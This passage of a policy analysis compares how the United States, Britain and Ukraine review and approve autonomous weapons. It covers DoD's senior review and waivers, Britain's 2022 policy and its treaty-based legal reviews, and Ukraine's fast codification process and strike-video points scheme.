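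For the next year or two, whether these checks are adequate will depend heavily on the weapon. They are probably good enough for an improved ship-defence gun, since the Navy has decades of test data and crews know how the gun behaves. They are a poor basis for trusting a new swarm that hunts vehicles near a town. Such a weapon needs thousands of varied trials, people who understand the local civilians, and a reviewer with the time and standing to refuse. DoD has reduced the staff who run trials and the staff who study local civilians, and the waiver lets it skip the review.

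### How Britain and Ukraine decide

Other armed forces also allow weapons to select targets without human approval of every attack, though they organise the decision differently.

| | United States | Britain | Ukraine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who approves a new autonomous weapon | Three senior officials, twice, unless the weapon is exempt or has a waiver | The Ministry of Defence's normal procurement chain, with senior officers responsible for AI | The Ministry of Defence, through its general procedure for drones and other equipment |
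| What the policy asks of humans | "Appropriate levels of human judgment" | "Context-appropriate human involvement" | Officials generally say that a person decides to strike |
| Basis of the legal review | DoD policy | The 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions | The 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions |

*Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, the policy Britain's Ministry of Defence published in 2022, rejects weapons that operate without meaningful human involvement throughout their life, but accepts that this involvement might consist of setting a weapon's limits before use. A British commander could therefore launch a weapon into a defined area to find its own targets, much as an American commander could. Further rules in 2024 required each major part of the ministry to appoint a senior officer responsible for its AI, so that an identifiable person answers for the risk.

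Britain has no counterpart to the three-person American review of autonomous weapons, but it examines the legality of every new weapon, as a treaty requires, and a minister cannot waive the treaty for urgent need. British governments have also said that they do not possess fully autonomous weapons and do not intend to develop them. In 2023 a House of Lords committee asked for an official definition of these weapons so that Parliament could tell whether this was true, but the government declined to adopt one. Without a definition, the promise restrains ministers much less than it appears to.

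Ukraine needs new drones within weeks, because Russian jamming can make a design useless in months. Its Ministry of Defence approves drones through "codification", which confirms a product's specifications and test results. The state can then buy it for the troops. The ministry has shortened this process considerably since 2022. Units can also buy equipment themselves and send complaints straight to the manufacturer. Ukraine has no well-known public rule like the US Directive 3000.09, which sends autonomous weapons to senior officials for review.

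Much of the checking therefore happens in combat. Ukrainian units upload video of their strikes to a government system. Confirmed hits earn them points, which they can exchange for more drones. The videos give the government a large, current record of what works, which American testers seldom have. But the scheme offers no similar reward for breaking off a doubtful attack. The record is also least complete for the drones that most need checking, because a drone that has switched to its own guidance after jamming may send back no video.

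Ukraine accepts these gaps because it is fighting an invasion, and delay also gets Ukrainians killed. Many of the civilians near its drones are its own citizens, so commanders have a strong reason to be careful even without a written rule. American forces usually fight abroad, where the civilians are mostly not American, and they choose the timing of more of their operations. DoD could copy Ukraine's fast collection of evidence from the front without copying its light approval process. But it would need people to study the recordings, and it has been cutting the test and civilian-harm staff who would do that work.
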